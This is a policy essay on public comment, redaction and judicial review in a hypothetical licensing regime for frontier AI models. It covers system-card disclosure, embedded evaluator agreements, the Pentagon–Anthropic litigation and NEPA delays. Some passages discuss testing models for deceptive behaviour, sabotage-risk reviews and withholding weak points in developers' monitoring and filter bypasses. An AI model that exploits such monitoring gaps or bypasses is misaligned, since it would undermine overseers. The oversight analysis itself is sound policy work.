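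Alder could still sue. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court treated permission to sell a hazardous pesticide as a benefit that the government may exchange for data, but refused to treat selling raisins the same way. Alder would argue that selling software is more like selling raisins, though a model dangerous enough to need approval looks more like a pesticide.

### Commercial secrets and dangerous details

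Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping some safety information private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These two kinds of information need different treatment, though the law often groups them together.

A strong public interest can justify revealing a commercial secret such as Alder's training method. Alder would lose an advantage over its rivals, but money can make up for that loss, and the method will probably be worth less in a year. The public interest can hardly ever justify publishing a working attack on the pumps, because the people who drink the water would bear the loss, and compensation is not much use to them.

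Some details also stay dangerous longer than others. A bypass is harmless once the developer has fixed it. Test questions lose their value if developers can train on them, but an agency can publish a set after retiring it. Instructions for making a pathogen may stay dangerous indefinitely.

Some information is hard to classify as either a trade secret or a safety risk. Anthropic told the evaluator METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Removing it protects Anthropic's business, and also protects the public if a faster AI race is more dangerous. An agency should be careful with this argument, because a developer could use it for almost any trade secret.

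### Sorting a system card

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The table sorts a card's usual contents for a docket on a model like Tamarack.

| Part of the card | On the docket | In summary | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and customers | All of it | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training | Whether the model crosses the legal threshold | Kinds of data | Methods, exact mixtures of data, costs |
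| Cyber tests | Scores, number of attempts, the previous model's scores | Kinds of system attacked | Questions still in use, working attacks |
| Biological tests | The conclusion and who ran the tests | Kinds of task | Questions, answers, anything that helps to make a weapon |
| Safeguards | Failure rates by language and kind of request | How the filters work | Bypasses that still work |
| Deceptive behaviour | How often testers saw it, and under what conditions | Transcripts | Weak points in the developer's monitoring |
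| Outside testing | The testers' own reports and terms of access | Evidence the developer had them remove | Whatever the rows above withhold |

A report that filters stopped 99.93 percent of misuse is nearly useless to the university laboratory unless it also includes the number of attempts and the languages the testers used. Publishing those facts would do Alder almost no harm. If the tests show a failure in Welsh, Alder can fix it before the docket opens, or the agency can delay publishing that one figure.

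How much information about training a docket needs depends on the legal question. In December 2025, the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades developers' openness, gave OpenAI a score of zero for its disclosure of how it acquires data. The company had offered one general sentence about public, partner and user information from its system card for o3 and o4-mini. That sentence would be enough for the utilities, but not for an author who believes that OpenAI copied her books. A statute limited to catastrophic risk would give her objection little weight anyway.

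The last row of the table reflects a different problem, which is that the developer writes the card. In its response to a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, OpenAI reported giving outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. But confidentiality agreements or the need for OpenAI's approval limited what the testers could publish, and OpenAI had the final say over the card. A docket should contain what the testers wrote, so commenters don't have to rely on the applicant's account of it.

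### Redaction under the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the developer decides first what to black out in its release-day report. It may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and its own "risk-prevention mechanisms". It must describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted text for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. These duties are sensible, but filters are risk-prevention mechanisms, so Alder could truthfully justify blacking out most of its account of Tamarack's filters.

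The rule for verifiers' reports is stricter and allows only redactions that are "reasonably necessary". If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. The university laboratory cannot request a review itself and would have to persuade one of those officials to do so. The procedure does not cover the release-day report, which is the one people would most want to read in time.

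Many comment periods also last thirty days. If Congress added a comment period for each model, a challenge made on the first day might not succeed until the last, so the statute should keep the docket open on the disputed point until some days after the ruling.

The bill then exempts verifiers' reports and supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act altogether. Ordinarily an agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the secret parts of a record, and a requester can sue if it doesn't. Under the bill, a requester would have no right to even the separable parts of these papers. The exemption may also make the general rules harder to update. The verifiers' reports would be the best evidence for changing them, but courts expect an agency to show the data behind a rule, and the public would have no right to see these reports. The department could publish combined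 figures instead, but with only three or four very large developers, each could probably work out a good deal about the others.

The public would see even less of some releases and orders. If a developer deploys a model confidentially for security reasons, it may delay publishing its report until the model's first ordinary release, as long as the Under Secretary has a copy. The Secretary of Commerce must publish final emergency orders and explain any redactions, but need not publish provisional orders. A restriction as short as June's could begin and end without a published order, although four congressional committees would get a copy within three days. Only the developer has a right to see the evidence at a hearing.

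### Protective orders and closed hearings

The Commerce Department investigates whether foreign companies are selling goods in the United States at unfairly low prices. In these antidumping cases, it already lets each side's lawyers read the other side's confidential costs and prices under a protective order. The lawyers may not show the figures to their own clients, and the department can bar those who do from future cases.

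The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets someone who wants to challenge a licence see security plans only if they show a need for the information, pass a background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. The licensing board can then hear the part of the dispute about those plans in private.

For Tamarack, an expert hired by the utilities could read the pump tests and tell the agency, in a confidential comment, that the testers had used a controller hardly any water plant owns. Such a comment would be as valuable as anything a public docket is likely to produce. But the procedure suits a few people who have an obvious stake and someone to pay for them, and businesses already have the advantage in both. An expert also can't forget Alder's methods when she takes her next job, so the agency might bar cleared readers from working for a rival for a year or two.

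### What evaluators could publish in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI tried something similar without a law. Anthropic gave staff from METR "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions, and that Hugging Face's policy chief said repeatable tests matter alongside access. If redactions remove the details of a test, outsiders can't repeat it.

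The first large result came from METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw internal test scores, computing figures and forecasts, interviewed staff, and concluded that progress was running at roughly twice its earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, list important evidence it could not discuss, and freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

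That gives a reader an expert's conclusion and a rough idea of what is missing, which is much more than the government has given anyone about its unpublished framework. But the reader cannot check the reasoning. A second expert's view would be useful because, as METR acknowledged, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A reader cleared to see the private version of a report can check whether the public summary is fair. In August Anthropic published a risk report on its models and gave METR a fuller private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version put the speed-up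 at less than a factor of two, while the private version described a higher figure as plausible. Someone commenting on the public version alone would have had little reason to question the number.

METR's earlier work lost less to redaction. METR read a copy of Anthropic's February risk report that included five passages missing from the public version, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions, including their scope and justification. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the danger from AI agents inside four companies, METR found no important redactions beyond those it noted. The subject may explain the difference, since a study of how fast a company does research involves its trade secrets throughout, while a study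 of whether its agents misbehave need not. A docket about Tamarack's filters would be closer to the second kind of study, so less of it might be redacted.

OpenAI's terms were tighter in some ways. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reported that in September the company wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on November 16. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers were disappointed because Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access.

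Two of the assessors, including Apollo Research, described their terms. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its conditions and limits in public essential to the deal. Apollo agreed that OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not "simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

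Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project whose unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Tamarack is an internal model until its release date, so an evaluator working under these terms could not publish results about it in time for the public to comment before release.

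A statute could borrow the better terms of these agreements, especially the right to report what is missing and the ban on hiding bad news. But the agreements let the company under examination control the redactions. Under a statute, a public official should decide them, with a short deadline and a right of appeal for both sides.

### Publishing the reasons for a refusal

The FDA has recently become more open about drugs it turns down. It long treated its refusal letters as confidential, which left companies free to describe them as they liked. In a 2015 analysis, FDA staff found that companies announcing a refusal had left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters about products it later approved. In September it added 89 about applications that were still pending or withdrawn, and it promised to publish new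 letters promptly. It still removes trade secrets and other confidential commercial information from the letters.

An AI agency could publish its refusal letters more easily than it could publish everything about an approved model. If it refuses Tamarack because the filters fail, describing the failure helps attackers much less, because the public cannot yet use Tamarack. Before publishing a letter, the agency should still check whether models already on sale have the same flaw. The letters would come too late to affect the decisions they explain, but they would show the utilities and small developers what the agency looks for.

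### What commenters could still contribute

| Arrangement | What outsiders could still contribute | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and methods published, dangerous details removed | Facts about pumps, missing languages, weak test design | Check individual attacks |
| Redaction by the developer, as in the FRONTIER Act | Facts about pumps, objections to the general standard | Dispute the filters' performance if Alder blacks it out |
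| Protective order | Detailed criticism from a few cleared experts | Debate that criticism in public |
| Evaluator's report with redacted evidence | Questions about the gaps and about the evaluator's terms | Test the reasoning |
| Refusal letters | Better comments on the next model or rule | Affect the refusal itself |
| Bare announcement that the model passed | Worry, support, and facts the agency might happen to need | Nearly everything else |

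Secrecy hinders some comments more than others. A utility can tell the agency that its members need six months to replace old software while knowing only that Tamarack can attack that software. The university laboratory needs the test methods and failure rates to show that the agency tested the filters badly. Heavy redaction would therefore leave a docket with useful facts about the outside world but almost no criticism of the tests.

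Public comment becomes a formality when the agency withholds the facts its decision depends on. This could easily happen under the FRONTIER Act, whose standard weighs benefits against risk. If Alder describes the benefits at length but redacts the risk, commenters can discuss the benefits but only guess at the danger. Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon will often be too dangerous to discuss in public. An agency would do better to send those tests to several experts who have security clearances and no ties to the developer, and to publish their conclusions and any dissent. The public could still usefully comment on who should get access to such a model and how the developer should check their identity.

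Before opening a docket, the agency could list the parts of its decision that public comments might still change, given what it can publish. If it can't name any, it should skip the comment period and explain the decision as fully as it safely can.

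## What courts would do with an approval or a refusal

An agency will probably take more care over its reasons if a judge will read them. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge asks only whether the agency reasoned properly, and doesn't decide whether Tamarack should go on sale.

### Four ways for an agency to lose

The modern test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a case about seat belts. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic belts, which work without any effort by the passenger. By 1981 the carmakers planned to use belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and drivers could permanently detach most of them. The department doubted that such belts would save many lives, so it cancelled the requirement. All nine justices agreed that it should first have considered requiring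 airbags. Five also thought it had dismissed the belts too quickly.

The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the cancellation as strictly as it would have a new requirement. That would matter for an AI regulator, whose policy may change after each election. Pierce (2026) cites a partial dissent by Justice William Rehnquist, who thought a change of administration was a perfectly good reason for an agency to reconsider. Under the majority's approach, new leaders may change course but must justify the change with evidence.

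A decision fails under *State Farm* if the agency relied on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted the evidence, or reached a conclusion too implausible to be explained by its expertise. The table applies these grounds to some badly reasoned decisions about Tamarack.

| Ground | A refusal that would fail | An approval that would fail |
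|---|---|---|
| Improper factor | Officials' notes show that they refused because Alder's chief executive had criticised the president | The agency gave weight to Alder's promise of a data centre in an important state |
| Important aspect ignored | The agency never considered approving Tamarack with work on industrial control software blocked | The agency never addressed the utilities' request for six months |
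| Contradicts the evidence | The letter blames the filters' failure in Welsh, though the agency's latest test shows that Alder has fixed it | The agency states that the filters work in every language, though its own test shows that they fail in Welsh |
| Implausible | The agency had just approved a rival's model with the same skills and weaker filters, and doesn't explain the difference | The agency concludes from 200 unsuccessful attacks that the filters stop 99.9 percent |

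The last approval fails because it rests on too few tests. If 200 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1.5 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The testers would need roughly 3,000 attempts without a success to support a figure of 99.9 percent.

A competent agency could probably defend either decision. It could refuse because nobody has tested the retrained filters, or approve because engineers need Tamarack to repair the pumps and Alder can switch it off. Judicial review mostly affects how the agency reasons, and a developer that wins in court may gain little. After *State Farm*, the department had to reconsider, and according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the requirement it then adopted did not begin to phase in until September 1, 1986.

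### How strict the judges are

Courts apply the same standard with very different strictness. The Supreme Court decided *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* 18 days before *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release nothing harmful, though nobody could be sure of that. The Court upheld the assumption without dissent, saying that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". A forecast of what attackers could do with Tamarack would have a good claim to the same deference. But the commission had openly discussed how uncertain its assumption was, so an agency that hid its doubts about Tamarack would have a weaker claim.

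The Supreme Court was much less forgiving in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had set pollution limits for 23 states after working out which controls would be cost-effective across all of them. Commenters asked whether the limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the EPA replied only that the rule would continue to apply to the rest. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, other courts had removed 12 states. Five justices halted enforcement against the challengers while the litigation continued. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting for the other four, thought that commenters had barely raised the point and that the number of states probably made no difference to the limits.

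Suppose a commenter asks an AI agency whether a pass mark of 99.9 percent still makes sense when AI agents can send a million requests. If the agency doesn't answer in writing, a court could suspend the pass mark in the same way, even if the agency had a good answer.

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) is closer to a licensing dispute. The FDA had refused to let companies sell flavoured e-cigarette liquids because the companies lacked strong evidence that the flavours helped adult smokers more than they attracted children. The companies complained that the agency's earlier guidance had not required such evidence. A lower court agreed that the FDA had changed the test after they applied, but a unanimous Supreme Court found the refusals consistent enough with the FDA's largely noncommittal guidance. The Court told the lower court to reconsider whether it mattered that the FDA had mistakenly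 left the companies' marketing plans unread after telling them the plans would be critical.

An agency can therefore keep some room to learn by issuing vague guidance, though this leaves applicants uncertain. It has much less room under a binding rule. If the rule sets a pass mark of 99.9 percent, the agency can't refuse Tamarack for scoring below 99.99 percent.

Agencies win in court more often than they lose. *What Do the Studies of Judicial Review of Agency Actions Mean?* (Pierce 2011) found that courts upheld agencies in about 70 percent of cases, and that the legal standard made little difference. *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein 2008) found that the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board won 64 percent of the appeals court cases it examined, but that the judges' politics mattered. Judges appointed by Democratic presidents voted to uphold 72 percent of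 liberal agency decisions and 55 percent of conservative ones. Republican appointees voted to uphold 58 percent of liberal decisions and 72 percent of conservative ones.

These rates cover only disputes that somebody thought worth taking to court, so they don't give the odds for an ordinary approval. An agency's loss in court also isn't always final. Schuck and Elliott (1990) found in *To the Chevron Station* that challengers who got a case sent back to the agency won major changes about 40 percent of the time.

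### Why Congress has to grant the power clearly

A well-reasoned refusal is still unlawful if the agency had no power to refuse. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must decide whether the agency had that power before they consider its reasons.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), holding that an obscure clause of the Clean Air Act did not let the EPA push power companies from coal to cleaner sources. The same year, it blocked an OSHA rule requiring vaccination or testing for about 84 million workers, because Congress had given OSHA power over workplace hazards, not public health in general. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval system for AI will need new legislation. They are surely right about any agency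 that tried to base one on a consumer protection or defence supply statute.

New legislation would also have to be precise, because *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended 40 years of judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. If Congress required approval for each "new model" without defining it, a court would decide whether a retrained Tamarack was new, giving the agency's view only as much weight as its arguments deserved.

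*Loper Bright* left in place courts' deference to agencies on facts and predictions. It also let Congress expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by using the word "reasonable". A careful statute would itself define "release" and "new model", then require safeguards to be adequate "as determined by the agency". Courts would still enforce the limits of that discretion.

### Who could sue

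Alder could sue over a refusal, since it would lose sales. Its business partners might be able to sue too. In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), the Supreme Court let shops challenge the FDA's refusal to authorize an e-cigarette they wanted to sell.

Someone who objects to an approval would find it harder to get into court. The Constitution requires anyone suing in federal court to have standing, which means a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court could remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors opposed to abortion challenged FDA decisions that made the drug mifepristone easier to get. They didn't prescribe it, and a unanimous Supreme Court found the harm they predicted to their own practices too remote. It added that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by researching and campaigning against a decision. A safety group that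 spent a year studying Tamarack would have the same problem.

The utilities have a better case. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), growers of ordinary alfalfa could challenge the approval of an engineered variety because they would have to pay for testing and other precautions against contamination. Utilities that must replace pump software can point to similar costs. But an attack on a pump, unlike the spread of pollen, depends on a criminal's decision, so the utilities would have to show that attackers would predictably use Tamarack. The agency's own test results might be their best evidence.

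People who drink the water would find it even harder to establish standing, the right to sue. Suppose Tamarack has a 1 percent chance of helping someone poison one of the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States. If every system is equally likely to be the target, a given customer's risk is one in five million. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, accepted a lifetime cancer risk of about one in 200,000 as enough for standing. A year later it indicated that plaintiffs need a substantial probability of harm. When the risk of a catastrophe is spread across the whole country, it may therefore give hardly anyone standing to sue before the catastrophe happens.

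A rival of Alder's might have the easiest route to court. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court let a radio station challenge a licence granted to a competitor, even though harm to the station was no reason to refuse the licence. It reasoned that a competitor might be the only party with enough interest to challenge the agency's errors.

### How the difference could tilt an agency

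Suppose Alder would sue over 60 percent of refusals, outsiders would manage to sue over 5 percent of approvals, and the agency would lose 30 percent of either kind of case. A refusal would then have an 18 percent chance of being overturned in court, and an approval a 1.5 percent chance. An official with a doubtful case and a small legal staff would therefore have a reason to approve.

But officials also fear being blamed for a disaster, which favours refusal, as critics of the FDA have long complained. And a developer that will need approval for its next model may not want to fight the agency over this one. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's ban in March but complied with the Commerce Department's export-control letter in June. Still, the opposing pressures are unlikely to balance, because a lawsuit comes within weeks, while a disaster may come after the official has left or not at all.

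Congress could correct part of the imbalance. It can give particular people procedural rights, though it can't abolish the constitutional test for standing by letting anyone sue. If a statute required the agency to notify operators of critical infrastructure and answer their comments, an operator with something concrete at stake could sue if the agency didn't. The operator wouldn't have to prove that a proper answer would have changed the decision. Congress could also require the agency to give written reasons for both approvals and refusals, which pesticide law doesn't do.

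A more useful remedy would be an appeal inside the government. The constitutional rules on standing bind courts, not agencies, so a statute could let anyone who commented appeal an approval to a small review board. The university laboratory could then show the board that the filters fail in Welsh without first having to show that the failure would harm the laboratory itself. The board would need a short deadline and the power to dismiss weak appeals, or rivals would use appeals to delay each other. A president could also pressure its members, so the board wouldn't replace the courts.

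### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Two rulings in 2026 show how far courts may disagree when the government cites national security. The dispute was about government purchasing rather than permission to release a model, but the judges had to review an official's claim that an AI company was dangerous.

The Department of War wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The formal determination of March 3 rested on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. According to Lawfare, the government was publicly known to have used such powers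 only once before, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026 (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25, 2026 (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

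| Issue | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a risk under the statute | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one |
| Whether open insistence on contract terms can count | No, because the statute is aimed at covert acts | Yes, because bad intent isn't required |
| The evidence | Slim, with the whole rationale in a four-page memorandum | "Ample support", including tasks Claude had refused for government users |
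| Notice to the company | Should have come before the decision, since there was no urgency | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision were enough |
| The reason for the decision | Retaliation for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation cancelled | Designation stands |

Much of the difference lies in the statutes. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court these were distinct agency actions. But the judges also differed in how much they trusted officials. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, quotes the majority on the need for "more deference" where national security is involved. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented,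 reading the Washington statute as covering only deceptive and intentionally subversive acts.

The judges drew opposite conclusions from the fact that Claude is a black box. At the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", which suggested that the department had reason to worry. Judge Lin noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If so, the danger couldn't explain why the government had singled out Anthropic. Lin's approach is better for anyone worried about favouritism, because a court following it would expect the agency to treat like cases alike.

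Judge Lin relied on dated documents to conclude that the department's stated reasons were a pretext. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the department's justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael was also negotiating the contract, and the department's rules called for an assessment from a different official. On March 17 he warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but he had dropped the claim by March 24. The day after the department finalised the designation, he emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

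Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agrees with Judge Lin that national security can't end judicial review, but objects that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason for the department to choose another supplier, which Judge Lin left it free to do, but a weaker reason to bar contractors from dealing with the company.

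The litigation isn't over. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal Judge Lin's ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) said on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

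The wording of a statute on AI releases may matter more than the standard of review. If Congress let an agency refuse any model that somebody "may" misuse, almost any refusal would meet that test, and a deferential court would have little to check. A judge would have more to test if the statute required the agency to identify a specific capability and show that the model has it to a greater degree than models already on sale.

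### Defensive paperwork and favouritism

Bagley, Pierce and other critics of heavy procedure would expect an agency that can lose in court over one unanswered comment to answer every comment at length, commission studies it doesn't need and put off decisions. The agency may also try to avoid judicial review. Mashaw and Harfst (1990), in *The Struggle for Auto Safety*, describe how the highway safety agency responded to court defeats in the 1970s by writing fewer safety standards and turning to recalls of defective cars, which were easier to defend but probably did less for safety.

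The AI equivalent of a recall would be a phone call asking a developer to delay or limit a release. The government's request that OpenAI limit its June launch left no formal decision for anyone to challenge. If written refusals are risky, officials will make more informal requests like this one. Congress could require officials to put any request to delay or limit a release in writing within a day or two, and to treat it as an order that a court can review.

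Supporters of strong review reply that nothing else reliably exposes favouritism. In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Pierce, who has complained about slow rulemaking, still urges the Supreme Court to keep a demanding version of the duty to give reasons. Congress and the press can also expose favouritism, but they can't make an agency hand over its file as quickly as a court can, and they can't cancel the decision. The Anthropic case partly supports this reply. Judge Lin's review uncovered the contradictory explanations, but another court then let the government exclude the company anyway.

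The burden of judicial review depends a good deal on what the agency has to defend. A statute could require the agency to answer only comments that would change its decision, close the record on the day the agency decides, and require courts to ignore mistakes that clearly made no difference. Judges would then spend less time on minor details in the agency's reply to comments and more on whether it had held Tamarack and its rivals to the same test.

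### When the model is already in use

A court that finds a mistake normally cancels the decision, which lawyers call vacatur. If the court cancels a refusal, Alder still has no approval, only an application that the agency must decide again. Cancelling an approval has a much bigger effect because it takes away the permission to sell. Outsiders can rarely get a court to hear their case, but those who do can win more than a refused developer can.

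If hospitals and repair engineers already rely on Tamarack, cancelling its approval could itself do harm. A court can instead send the decision back to the agency but leave it in force, which is called remand without vacatur. In choosing, the court weighs how serious the mistake was against how much disruption cancellation would cause. Judge Lin cited a case in which an appeals court left an unlawful approval in place because cancelling it might have caused blackouts. She saw no comparable danger in her case, since the Pentagon's designation had been on hold for over five months and the government had not shown any harm.

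Under this test, if the agency failed to answer the utilities but could probably do so within a month or two, the court might remand the approval and leave Tamarack on sale. If the filters didn't work, the court should cancel the approval, or at least the part covering industrial control software.

Full review may take too long to matter. Anthropic filed its case in the D.C. Circuit on March 9 and waited 200 days for the ruling, even on an expedited schedule. A developer might release two newer models in that time. The decision on whether to grant a stay, which suspends the agency's action until the court rules, will therefore often matter more than the final ruling. In making that decision, the court considers who is likely to win, who would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and what the public interest requires.

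These early decisions can go either way on similar facts. By late March, Judge Lin had temporarily blocked the designation before her, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other one. The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An agency that refused a model on security grounds could expect courts to make the same comparison, which would usually favor the agency.

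A stay of a refusal also does little for a developer, since suspending the refusal doesn't create an approval. Alder needs a quick final answer. Congress could send all these cases to one court, require challengers to file within ten days, and ask for a ruling within 60 days. That is very short for a technical dispute, so the court would need judges or advisers who already understood the tests.

A stay of an approval comes too late once people have downloaded the model's weights. For open-weight models, the statute should therefore make the developer wait perhaps two weeks between approval and release, so that someone with standing has time to ask a judge for a stay.

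## What environmental review shows about delay

Americans associate the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) with delays much longer than a two-week wait before release. Since January 1970, the act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a decision before making it, usually with public comment and sometimes with a lawsuit afterwards. A docket for each AI model would also combine study, public comment and the possibility of a lawsuit, so NEPA's record helps show what could go wrong.

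### The steps of a review

NEPA covers "major federal actions", which include permits for private projects. The amount of study depends on how much harm the agency expects.

1. The agency checks whether the action belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect, such as routine repairs. If it does, the agency can use a categorical exclusion, which takes days or weeks according to the Clean Air Task Force (2026).
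2. If the agency expects no significant effect, or doesn't know, it writes a short environmental assessment. This ends either in a finding of no significant impact or in a decision to do the full study.
3. If the agency expects a significant effect, it prepares an environmental impact statement. The House Committee on Natural Resources (2025) describes the usual sequence: a public notice, a discussion of what to study, a draft with at least 45 days for comment, a final version, a 30-day wait and a decision.
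4. Opponents can sue, arguing that the agency studied too little or chose the wrong level of review.

A full statement must also compare the project with alternatives, including doing nothing.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, but it doesn't require them to reject harmful ones. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency may report that a road will destroy a wetland and then approve the road. Any power to refuse the road has to come from another law. If Congress copied NEPA for AI without adding a power to refuse approval, an agency could publish a thorough account of how Alder's model Tamarack breaks into pump software, and Alder could still sell the model the next day.

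### How many reviews, and how long they take

Very few NEPA reviews are full environmental impact statements. In 2014 the GAO reported an estimate from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, that about 95 percent of reviews were exclusions, under 5 percent were assessments and under 1 percent were full statements. The White House's *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting* (2025) also put full statements at roughly one percent.

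That one percent can take years. The council once reported that full reviews averaged 54 months and more than 600 pages without appendices. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), the latest release of this data, gives a median of 2.2 years for statements finished in 2024, 28 percent less than in 2020. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 54 months ran to the agency's decision and the 2.2 years stop at the final statement. A few decade-long reviews also raise an average far more than a median.

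Even the lower figure would be far too long for approving AI deployments. The exclusions are more encouraging, because they show that an agency can make most of its decisions quickly if it sorts them well at the start.

### How a project can win in court and still lose years

Estimates of how common NEPA suits are differ mainly because researchers count different things. *Measuring the Burden* (2020), by John Ruple and Kayla Race, used 13 years of the council's litigation data to estimate that opponents sued over about one in 450 NEPA decisions. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2023), by Bennon and Wilson, covered only 355 major projects that finished a federal study between 2010 and 2018, and found that 28 percent faced a suit before development began. The Smokey Wire's *High Litigation Rates for Energy Projects* (2023) quotes Bennon and Wilson's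 rates by industry, including nearly two-thirds for solar, 50 percent for pipelines and 38 percent for wind.

Both estimates can be right, since small projects such as footpath repairs rarely lead to lawsuits. Releasing a much more capable model is closer to building a pipeline. If the AI agency did six full reviews a year, as in the earlier example, and opponents sued over 28 percent of them, it would face about two suits a year.

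The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* examined 387 NEPA cases that reached federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71 percent of the challenges to energy projects in that study, but the litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

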